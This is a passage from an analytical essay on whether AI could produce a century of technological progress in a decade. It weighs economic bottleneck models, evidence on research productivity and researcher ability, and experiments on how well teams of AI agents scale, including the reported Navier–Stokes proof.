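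Benjamin Jones expects a second bottleneck when the results of research reach the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that fast fields can make up for slow ones because overall progress is an average. Jones replies that people need goods from all fields together, so the slow ones drag the average down. For example, someone cured of heart disease can still develop dementia. This is a strong reason to doubt that incomes or lifespans would grow ten times as fast, but the advances in the fast fields would still be real.

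Much smaller gains would also matter. Total factor productivity in the United States has grown about 1.8 percent a year since the late nineteenth century. A 1.44-fold speed-up, the lowest limit in the table, would raise that to 2.6 percent. Over 150 years, productivity would grow almost 50-fold instead of about 14-fold.

### When intelligence saturates

Kording, an AI researcher, and Marinescu, an economist, divide the economy differently in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). Their intelligence sector includes everything that someone could do remotely, and their physical sector includes everything else. Surgery and classroom teaching are in the physical sector, even though they require a lot of thought. In their model, AI can take over the intelligence sector completely, while robots improve more slowly.

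AI can help the physical sector waste less, but it can't fully replace physical equipment. Kording and Marinescu simulate an economy in which the stock of AI doubles every six months and the physical sector's equipment stays fixed. Output and wages rise at first and then level off, which they call saturation. If AI and the physical sector can easily replace each other, output and wages continue to grow without limit.

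The simulation's estimate of how easily one input can replace another comes from a study of capital and labour in manufacturing, so the simulation shows what follows from that estimate but cannot confirm it. The modellers acknowledge this and want economists and AI researchers to debate such numbers instead of the outcomes. The model also concerns output and wages more than invention. An AI that discovered how to build better robots would change the physical sector, which the simulation leaves unchanged.

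### Can the ceiling rise?

Every ceiling in these models rises in proportion to the scarce input, so with ten times as much laboratory equipment, research could go ten times as far before levelling off. If thinking and equipment have equal weights and ρ is −0.2, a century of progress in a decade would require at least 20 times as much equipment by the end of the decade.

Some of that could come from higher spending. If thinking became almost free, laboratories could shift the two-thirds of their budgets that now goes on wages to equipment, tripling the amount they buy. Research takes only about 3 percent of the economy, and governments and companies could triple that share if the returns were high enough. Together, these changes would multiply spending on equipment by nine, though laboratories would still need technicians, and suppliers would probably raise their prices.

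The rest would have to come from better or cheaper equipment. This is possible in some fields. The cost of reading a genome, for example, has fallen by several orders of magnitude within a couple of decades. A commenter on Amodei's essay suggested that experiments could run at least ten times as fast with humanlike robots as with people carrying them out. In Noahpinion, Smith argues more broadly that although the number of people depends on birth rates, an economy can reinvest its output in data centres and robots, so both thinking and manual work can grow as long as there are materials and power to build more machines.

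In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects that the economists' models don't let anyone direct research at the bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas, which improves all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would have strong reasons to focus research on whatever task was holding them back. Coey also suggests adding AI workers whose number can grow with investment, and letting AI change the numbers that describe how research works. For instance, AI might make it easier to combine old results, so that discoveries don't get harder as quickly.

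These changes are plausible, and each would speed up growth in the model, but Coey doesn't say by how much. He admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Directing research at a bottleneck also works only if research can remove it, and clinical trials are still slow even though companies have wanted faster ones for decades.

Estimates of ρ may also be too pessimistic because they describe what people can do at short notice. A restaurant with one oven gains little tonight from hiring five more cooks, but by next month the owner could buy another oven or put more salads on the menu. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, capital replaces labour more easily once firms have time to automate new tasks. Kording and Marinescu also accept that technology could gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones.

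The history of computers suggests that time alone doesn't always make replacement easy. Companies had about 25 years to reorganise around ever cheaper computing, but the share of income they paid for it fell. For nearly all of that period, though, computers could only follow instructions, so people had to work out how to use them. An AI that could do a researcher's intellectual work could also look for ways to reorganise the laboratory, and data from those years can't show how many it would find.

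## What more researchers and abler researchers have done for technology so far

The United States increased its research effort 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, but technology was advancing no faster at the end of that period than at the beginning. Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with technological progress in the whole economy and in several industries. Their comparison is the main evidence on what large increases in research have achieved.

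### Progress per researcher

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the yearly growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and 400 researchers later do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level.

The number of researchers in these figures is total spending on research divided by the average income of American men with degrees, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. A laboratory with ten researchers that spends as much on equipment as on wages therefore counts as roughly twenty. "Research effort" here includes equipment as well as thinking.

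Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Estimates of that increase range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's research is counted. Intel's own research effort rose 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

| What improved | Period | Research effort | Progress per unit of effort |
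|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold |
| Corn yields (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | Up 5-fold | Down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold |
| Number of new drugs | 1970–2014 | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold |
| Survival of heart disease (effort measured by publications) | 1968–2011 | Up 5-fold | Down 5-fold |
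| Productivity of the American economy | 1930s–2000s | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |

Cotton is an exception only if research on pesticides and herbicides counts. With seed research alone, its research productivity also fell, nearly fourfold.

Despite these falls, the extra research advanced technology, and the idea production function gives a rough estimate of how much. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β, the exponent for fishing out, at 3.4, and assume no loss from stepping on toes. If technology starts out growing 1.5 percent a year and research effort stays the same for 80 years, then by this formula growth slows to 0.3 percent and technology ends up 1.6 times as advanced. If research effort instead grows fast enough to keep growth at 1.5 percent, technology ends up 3.3 times as advanced.

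By the same formula, ten years with 100 times the research effort from the first day would produce about 77 years of progress at the old rate. So falling research productivity alone is no reason to reject MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, which already allows for it. But nobody has ever multiplied research effort by 100 overnight, and the formula's 100-fold increase applies to laboratories as well as thinking.

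Steady growth can also hide what extra effort might have done. Bloom and colleagues note that chip companies often treated the doubling of transistors as a target. If they did whatever research the next doubling required, their effort grew because the task got harder. In that case, the record doesn't show what would have happened if the industry had spent 18 times as much in 1971.

### Is it ideas that have become harder to find?

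Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 draft, questions the use of steady percentage growth as the benchmark. By that benchmark, going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 is the same achievement as going from one billion to two billion. If we count the transistors added each year instead, output per chip researcher rose more than 100,000-fold.

The choice matters much less for corn, because yields only about doubled. Even measured in bushels, output per seed researcher fell at least 25-fold. Bloom and colleagues concede that their paper's title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is still the right question here, because "a century of progress in a decade" is a claim about growth rates.

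Percentages also make it hard to compare fields. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but β for chips is only 0.2, which means that each doubling of transistor density raised the effort needed for the next by about 15 percent. For the whole economy, a doubling of productivity makes the same growth rate about ten times as hard to maintain. Extra effort can therefore produce many more doublings in some fields than in others, although doubling the transistors on a chip is a much smaller achievement than doubling what an economy can produce.

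*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It follows the patents of American firms over 45 years and studies separately how research leads to patents and how patents relate to growth. Patents per unit of research rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also raised their output per worker faster, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The growth that patents don't account for declined.

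If patents measure ideas well, Fort and colleagues have found that researchers are as productive as ever and that something else has slowed growth. But patents vary in how much invention they represent, because a company can split one invention into several patents or file them mainly to keep competitors away. The steady relationship between patents and output per worker is some evidence that patents have kept their value, but firms growing for other reasons may also patent more.

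EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article on a policy group's website, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is more researchers, which AI could supply. But if Fort and colleagues are right, AI researchers would produce more inventions without removing whatever has slowed growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine article, suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

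### Did the average researcher become less able?

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) attribute part of the fall in research productivity to the recruitment of less able researchers. The share of Americans who work in research has tripled since the 1960s. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, and Noahpinion quotes a range of 37 to 53 percent from the paper.

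Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from their pay. Researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the borderline of the profession are less able than the average member. Pay among researchers has also become more unequal, as we would expect if the profession kept its best people while adding less able ones. Ekerdt and Wu attribute the decline in average ability mainly to the growth of college education. The share of graduates who become researchers fell.

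Pay is an imperfect guide, because it also became more unequal among other graduates, and ability isn't the only possible reason. Test scores provide other evidence. In their appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare the aptitude scores of two groups of young Americans, first surveyed in 1979 and 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers scored lower in the later group than in the earlier one, while other people's scores hardly changed. They also cite Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, who found that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped after a policy change in 2002 expanded enrolment.

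The pattern is similar for patents. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could explain some of this difference.

Lower ability cannot explain the whole fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues found that productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. Halving the average researcher's ability would account for a twofold fall, leaving a fourfold fall to explain. Lower ability may explain even less than that, because Bloom and colleagues measured research effort as spending divided by graduates' pay, which already gives less weight to researchers who earn less. This correction fails if the average graduate has also become less able, as Ekerdt and Wu's main explanation implies. Bloom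 and colleagues mention the problem, and got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of graduates' pay.

Ekerdt and Wu find that growth models predict a long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high when they separate the fall in researchers' ability from fishing out. This means that β is little more than half the usual estimate. In the earlier calculation with MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, a century of progress in a decade needed about 620 times the research effort. Dividing β by 1.85 reduces this to about 150 times.

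### What the most able people achieve

If less able researchers slow progress, more able ones should speed it up. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) tested this with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which teenagers solve six difficult problems for up to 42 points. They collected the scores of all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000, then looked up their doctorates, publications, citations and prizes.

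Participants with higher scores were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and on average they published more and were cited more. Points on the hardest problems predicted these outcomes particularly well. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department.

The last comparison exaggerates what ability adds to mathematics. About nine participants in the whole sample won a Fields Medal, so the estimate rests on very few people. The medal also goes to at most four mathematicians every four years, so the number of medals would stay the same even if every mathematician became twice as able. Publications and citations are better measures of what ability adds, though mathematicians also compete for those.

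Participants from low-income countries later published 34 percent fewer papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than people from rich countries with the same scores. This supports part of Chollet's argument about environments, since equally talented people achieved less in worse conditions. But even among teenagers who had qualified for their national teams, those with higher scores tended to achieve more, with no sign that extra ability stopped mattering near the top of the human range.

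*Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* reports that in economics, too, the rankings MIT's department gives to doctoral applicants predict their later research success remarkably well. But Agarwal and Gaule cite a Finnish study by Aghion and colleagues (2017) that found only a fairly weak link between scores on a visual and spatial reasoning test and the chance of becoming an inventor.

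We can't infer much from this about minds far beyond the human range. A farmer who finds that each extra kilogram of fertiliser raises the yield, up to the ten kilograms he has tried, still doesn't know what a thousand would do. Mathematics is also a favourable field for finding benefits from ability, because mathematicians need hardly any equipment and rarely wait for experiments. Agarwal and Gaule count a score as talent whether it came from innate ability or from practice, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a better brain.

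### Population and technology over the long run

A much longer record links technology to the number of people. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer (1993) assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone else can then use it. Twice as many people would therefore make technology grow twice as fast. For most of history, better technology led mainly to more people, because populations grew until food ran short. So if Kremer is right, population should have grown faster as it got larger.

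As far as anyone can tell, world population grew faster as it got larger for most of the past million years. It took more than a century to grow from one billion to two billion, and then only about 47 years to reach four billion. By Kremer's simplest rule, that the growth rate is proportional to population, the next doubling should have taken about half as long, or 24 years. It took 48 because people had fewer children as they got richer, which Kremer's fuller model allows for.

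Kremer also compares regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. Eurasia and Africa together had the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500, their levels of technology broadly followed the same order. Kremer estimates that Eurasia and Africa then supported about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about a third of a person, and Australia about a fortieth.

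The regional comparison is suggestive, but it covers only a handful of regions, and they differed in other ways, such as which animals and crops people could domesticate. Estimates of ancient populations are also largely guesswork. Population size alone can't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and not in China, which had many times as many people. And a larger population provides more labor, tools and customers as well as more thinking, so even a perfect correlation between population and technological progress wouldn't show how much the thinking contributed.

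Twentieth-century evidence also contradicts the simplest version of Kremer's rule, in which progress is proportional to the number of people looking for ideas. Under that rule, the 23-fold increase in American research should have made technology grow 23 times as fast, but it did not.

### Sudden increases in funding

Gradual growth in research is weak evidence of what happens when effort jumps. The best-known recent jump came between 1998 and 2003, when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from about $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion. After inflation, the increase was closer to two-thirds.

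During a temporary surge in funding, universities built laboratories and hired researchers, who applied for grants of their own. This larger workforce needed permanently higher funding, but the budget stopped growing, and the share of applications that won funding fell from about 30 percent to about 20 percent by 2006.

The money's effect on medicine is harder to determine. According to Bloom and colleagues, new drugs per unit of pharmaceutical research reached a low in 2007, then roughly doubled by 2014. Drugs often take more than a decade to develop, so the rise could be a delayed result of the NIH increase, but it could equally be a result of cheaper gene sequencing or faster regulatory approval.

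Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. They used quirks in the NIH's grant rules that give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. So extra research money does produce extra inventions, but we can't infer from small differences in funding what a hundredfold increase would do.

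The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in the five years after President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971. Bloom and colleagues find that the years of life saved per cancer publication or clinical trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, before a long decline. So for about a decade, years of life saved seem to have grown faster than research effort.

However, their measure depends on how many patients survive for five years after diagnosis. If doctors find a tumour two years earlier, the patient survives two years longer after diagnosis even if he dies on the same day. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, rose until 1991, partly because of smoking, and then fell for decades. Measured research productivity was therefore rising while the death rate got worse, and falling when it improved. This is a good reason to distrust the measure, though it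 doesn't show that cancer research became more productive after 1991.

### Equipment grew as well

The extra money in all these surges paid for equipment as well as researchers, just as the Manhattan Project paid for factories as well as physicists. Since the early 1960s, the use of equipment, materials and other non-labour inputs in American research has grown much faster than the research workforce. Benjamin Jones notes that economists who study innovation have focused less on machines than on people.

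Nobody has multiplied the amount of thinking done in a laboratory science while holding the equipment fixed, so the historical record can't show how much of past progress came from thinking alone.

The closest thing to such a case is again in mathematics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States, where the number of university posts did not grow to match. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) that Americans who worked on the same topics as the newcomers published less, and that some moved to less prestigious universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that these papers greatly increased the total.

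Even in mathematics, which needs almost no equipment, adding able people produced little extra output when academic posts were scarce. An AI mathematician doesn't need a professorship, so that limit wouldn't apply to it. The Soviet mathematicians who came to America also increased the number of mathematicians there only modestly, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply that number many times over.

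## What human-level AI would gain from speed, numbers and coordination

The Soviet mathematicians who moved to America thought no faster than the Americans and had to find posts in the same departments. AI no cleverer than those mathematicians could think faster, run in far larger numbers and work together more closely. All three would add to the hours of thinking that go into research, but the value of an extra hour depends heavily on which of the three it comes from.

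### A fast mind that is no cleverer

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, doubted that speed could make up for a lack of ability. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Presumably it wouldn't, because extra time wouldn't give a dog the ability to do algebra.

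Human-level AI would start from a better position, since people can already do research and build on what others have written. Speed should therefore help with any problem that a good researcher would eventually solve by thinking. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993. An AI of the same ability that did 42 times as much work per week would need about two months. Einstein, however, spent most of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity and electromagnetism, and never found one. At 42 times the speed, he would have done the same work in under nine months but probably still failed, because physicists had yet to discover much of what they now know about the forces inside atoms.

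The figure of 42 comes from Patel's estimate of how much an automated researcher could do in a week. Speed accounts for a factor of ten, and the rest comes from working around the clock. Working around the clock helps less in a laboratory than in mathematics because cell cultures already grow overnight. If an experiment finishes at 3 a.m., an AI on duty saves only the hours until somebody would have arrived. The factor of ten also assumes that the AI succeeds about as often as a person does. If it needs five attempts where a person needs one, it is only twice as fast.

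### Why a thousand copies are worth less than a thousandfold speed

A worker who is 1,000 times as fast can do everything that 1,000 ordinary workers can, but the reverse isn't always true. The fast worker can spend a thousandth of the day on each ordinary worker's job and finish them all by evening, without having to explain anything to colleagues.

Suppose a proof needs 30 steps, each of which takes a researcher a 40-hour week and depends on the step before. A worker 1,000 times as fast as the researcher would finish in 72 minutes. A thousand workers at ordinary speed could divide up the ideas to try at each step, but if understanding and checking each result takes a day, they would need at least 30 days.

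The exponent λ in the idea production function represents this loss. If λ is 0.5, then 1,000 workers achieve as much as one worker who is about 32 (√1,000) times as fast. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Ord notes that this range is close to economists' estimates for human teams.

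| λ | Worth of 1,000 copies | Worth of a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 15,800 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 251 |

The formula overestimates the speedup from very large numbers of researchers. With λ at 0.5, a billion researchers would finish any year-long project in 17 minutes. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them joined it, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

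Trammell proposes that only a limited number of workers can usefully do research at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, which includes anything that helps people or machines divide work and recombine the results. An accurate simulator of a factory, for example, would raise the limit by letting many engineers test changes at the same time. He thinks the limit rarely mattered when researchers were scarce, but could matter a great deal if their number grew extremely fast. He still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but says we can't use past growth rates to predict when.

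AI companies can add copies of a model more easily than they can speed it up. More chips let them run more copies, but each copy thinks faster only if the chips or the software get faster. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, and most of that growth comes from extra copies.

### What copies gain from each other

Copies of a trained AI researcher can start with everything the original has read on the current project. Unlike human recruits, they presumably won't leave to start a competitor. Trammell expects easy copying to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together productively. Copies can also share code and experimental records directly, and a company can give them all the same aim, whereas human colleagues may compete for promotion.

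The LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* claims that copies have a further advantage because their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are identical, so any extra training that improves one copy can improve them all. A commenter objected that this works only if lessons from different copies can be combined. Nobody yet knows how to merge a million copies, each trained on a different speciality, into one model that is good at every speciality. The commenter, who had sometimes been unable to follow their own code from the night before, was also unsure that identical minds would understand each other perfectly.

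Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy can solve 30 percent of a set of problems. If the copies failed independently, ten of them would together solve 97 percent. If instead every copy fails on the same half of the problems and solves 60 percent of the rest, each still solves 30 percent, but even a million copies together can't solve more than half. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, though they are now much less varied.

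Communication can spread one agent's early mistake to the others. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes agents that search the web for the answer to a difficult question and post what they find on a shared board. When all the agents could read the board at any time, about one team in three settled on a wrong first candidate and kept it as the final answer. The remedy was to have some agents post findings without reading anyone else's, so that they gathered evidence independently.

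### The slow corporations

Many people find it hard to judge how much a company would gain from a huge, fast workforce, because no company has one. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland suggest first asking how much a company would lose from a small, slow workforce. They imagine three AI companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
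|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | Today's mixture | Everyone world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they fit 50 years of work into one. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match all of SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. If so, they argue, moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly faster, has to explain why returns should fall off so sharply at the level where human researchers happen to be.

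The staff numbers are deliberately uneven, with a fivefold increase from 800 to 4,000 people and a 50-fold increase from 4,000 to 200,000. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that λ falls from 0.7 to 0.3 as the workforce grows, so each increase raises effective thinking about threefold. AutomatedCorp has about 150 times NormalCorp's effective thinking (50 from speed times three from numbers), before counting its abler staff. Anyone who guesses 20-fold is already assuming that the fixed supply of compute will cancel most of this gain.

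The losses might be larger than the gains because NormalCorp has presumably chosen a sensible balance between staff and compute, and both other companies are far from that balance. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where losing nearly all the water ruins the crop but having 100 times as much hardly helps. If the earlier formula with a ceiling has equal weights and ρ = −1, cutting the thinking to a hundredth cuts research about 50-fold, while multiplying it by 100 slightly less than doubles research. Someone who accepts that formula can agree that SlowCorp would do far less research and still expect little gain from AutomatedCorp.

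Greenblatt and Lifland reply that AI researchers now have over ten million times as much compute as they had in 2012, so the field has progressed with very different ratios of compute to staff. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R and D*, answered that the scarce input may be the number of experiments near the largest feasible size, which did not grow in the same way. Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than we do. The aliens could use the wheat argument to conclude that thinking at our speed would hardly help them, and we might be in their position.

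The thought experiment also assumes the AI researchers are as varied as people. It is probably somewhat unfair to SlowCorp, because human employees need part of a week to get started.

It gives a different answer for other sciences. If a biology laboratory's staff were awake for only one week a year, while the incubators and mice carried on without them, they could start an experiment on ageing in one waking week and read the results two or three years later. Their progress would therefore slow by much less than a factor of ten. By Greenblatt and Lifland's reasoning, such a laboratory should also gain much less from staff who think 50 times as fast.

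### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers can now vary the number of AI workers and measure the effect. Naam reviewed the evidence in an October 2026 guest post on Noahpinion and concluded that extra agents mainly help by solving many problems sooner. He found that the gain on harder problems shrinks very quickly as the team grows and may stop altogether, but cautioned that he had less data than he would like.

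In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten, according to Understanding AI. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

The largest controlled experiment is *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research. It gave teams of agents six hours to rebuild pieces of software from scratch, without internet access or a manager. Each agent claimed a task, told the others and merged its finished work into a shared copy. Across five very hard projects, the average share of tests that the software passed rose from 19 percent with one agent to 29 percent with 128. For pandoc, a program that converts documents, it rose from 34 percent with one agent to 51 percent with 128 and 55 percent with 1,024. Each doubling of the pandoc team added about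 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points after that.

In the pandoc project, the team of 128 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests by the half-hour check, the team of 32 by the one-hour check and the team of eight by the 90-minute check. So 16 times as many agents were about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. This is a rough figure from one project, but it is close to Ord's range.

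A larger team also uses more compute, and teams often lose their advantage when a single agent gets the same amount. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team on questions that took several steps of reasoning. One reason is that agents lose information when they pass work to each other. The exceptions were weaker models and garbled texts, where dividing the material helped filter out the noise. *PACE* (2026) adds that teams in the Stanford study did better only with a budget of 100 tokens, too few for either side to finish its reasoning. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the compute only matched a single agent on simulated household tasks.

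These comparisons matter more for the cost of the compute than for how soon something is invented, because a company in a hurry might use ten times the compute to finish in a third of the time.

How well a team of AI agents performs compared with a single agent depends heavily on the task. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* summarises 180 experiments by Google and MIT researchers. On financial analysis, where agents could study sales, costs and markets separately, a team with a coordinator scored 81 percent higher than one agent. On planning in the game Minecraft, where each action changes what the player can do next, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than one agent. In general, teams stopped being worthwhile once a single agent could succeed about 45 percent of the time.

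How well a fixed number of agents performs also depends on how they are divided into teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing 100 agents on tasks where a program could score every attempt. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 agents working separately on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks used for that comparison.

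Their explanation is that agents do better on average when they collaborate, but a single team has only one chance at an unusually good result. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.5 above it. Going from 100 attempts to ten therefore lowers the best result by about one standard deviation, but teamwork can raise it by more than that.

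Large groups can also fail to agree. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard showed each agent part of a national flag and asked the group to name the country. According to *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian magazine Mreža, groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses.

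The game ended when 85 percent of the agents agreed for three rounds in a row, or when they ran out of turns. Any camp with more than 15 percent of the agents could prevent agreement, so the rule may have caused part of the problem. The agents also had no way to test their answer, whereas an engineer who isn't sure which of two designs is better can build both. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that the best group size depends on the task, and that teams of different models did better than teams of copies.

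### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The most famous use of a large team is in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal system solved a problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. According to the proof, a smooth flow can break down within a finite time, with speeds that grow without limit.

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, and that roughly 10,000 agents then spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate that this would have cost around $22 million at retail prices.

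The total comes to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent, but a single agent would probably not have needed a century. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, the 10,000 agents progressed 100 to 630 times as fast as one agent would have, so a single agent would have needed between one and six years, if it could have kept track of its work for that long.

OpenAI has not tested how many agents the problem required. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents there, said in interviews that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, giving most of it to the underlying model. His job gives him a reason to praise both the model and the teamwork.

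The problem may also have been close to being solved. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes how Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems with AI's help for almost a year and made a breakthrough in August. OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems.

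Another OpenAI model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had checked the code and confirmed that it states the official problem. Mathematicians told NPR that they believe the 166-page written proof is correct, but that it is very hard to read and has taught them little so far.

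In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code proves the theorem but show that it does not follow the written proof. At one point, the written proof claims a stronger bound than the code proves, and the two use different arguments. They do not say that the written proof is wrong. The theorem is therefore probably true, but whether the written proof is correct remains an open question.

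### More problems or harder ones?

Extra copies are much better at solving more problems than at solving harder ones. Suppose each step up in difficulty makes an attempt ten times less likely to succeed. If 1,000 copies attempt the same problem, they can solve one three steps harder than a single copy could, and a million copies can solve one six steps harder. But if the 1,000 copies work on separate problems of the original difficulty, they solve about 1,000 times as many as a single copy would. Many ordinary solutions may advance technology more than a few brilliant ones, provided somebody has the equipment to test them all.

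Naam's main concern is whether AI can keep improving itself, which he thinks will require conceptual breakthroughs. He contrasts experiments on large teams of agents with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. No experiment on large teams has found returns like that.

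However, Naam measures the gain on harder problems largely by test scores, while the models concern rates of progress. A score can't exceed 100 percent, so it must eventually flatten. In the pandoc experiment, each doubling of the team adds less to the score than the last, but the team's speed grows with its size to the power of about 0.4. Time is the better measure of how soon an invention would arrive, at least for problems that a smaller team would eventually solve.

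Even if the exponent λ were 0.4, technological progress could still accelerate a lot. In the idea production function, making technology advance ten times as fast would then take an immediate 316-fold increase in research effort, compared with 21.5-fold at MacAskill and Moorhouse's 0.75. AI effort that grew 25-fold a year would increase 316-fold in less than two years. This calculation assumes that an exponent from teams of 128 also holds for teams of millions, which Trammell doubts.

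The exponent may also improve with training. Brown says that earlier models had learned to reason alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, and that OpenAI now trains some models in groups. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that models are learning to organise the work themselves, contrary to his earlier expectation that people would have to design organisations for AI agents. The agents in the *Agensh* experiment also developed specialised roles and procedures for reviewing each other's work, without being told to.

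One result contradicts Naam more directly. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams of agents outscored single agents on certain tests, even when the single agents had plenty of time and compute. On one task, only the team reached the end. A few examples can't show how common this is, but they suggest that teams can sometimes do tasks that a single agent can't, perhaps because the whole task doesn't fit in one agent's working memory.

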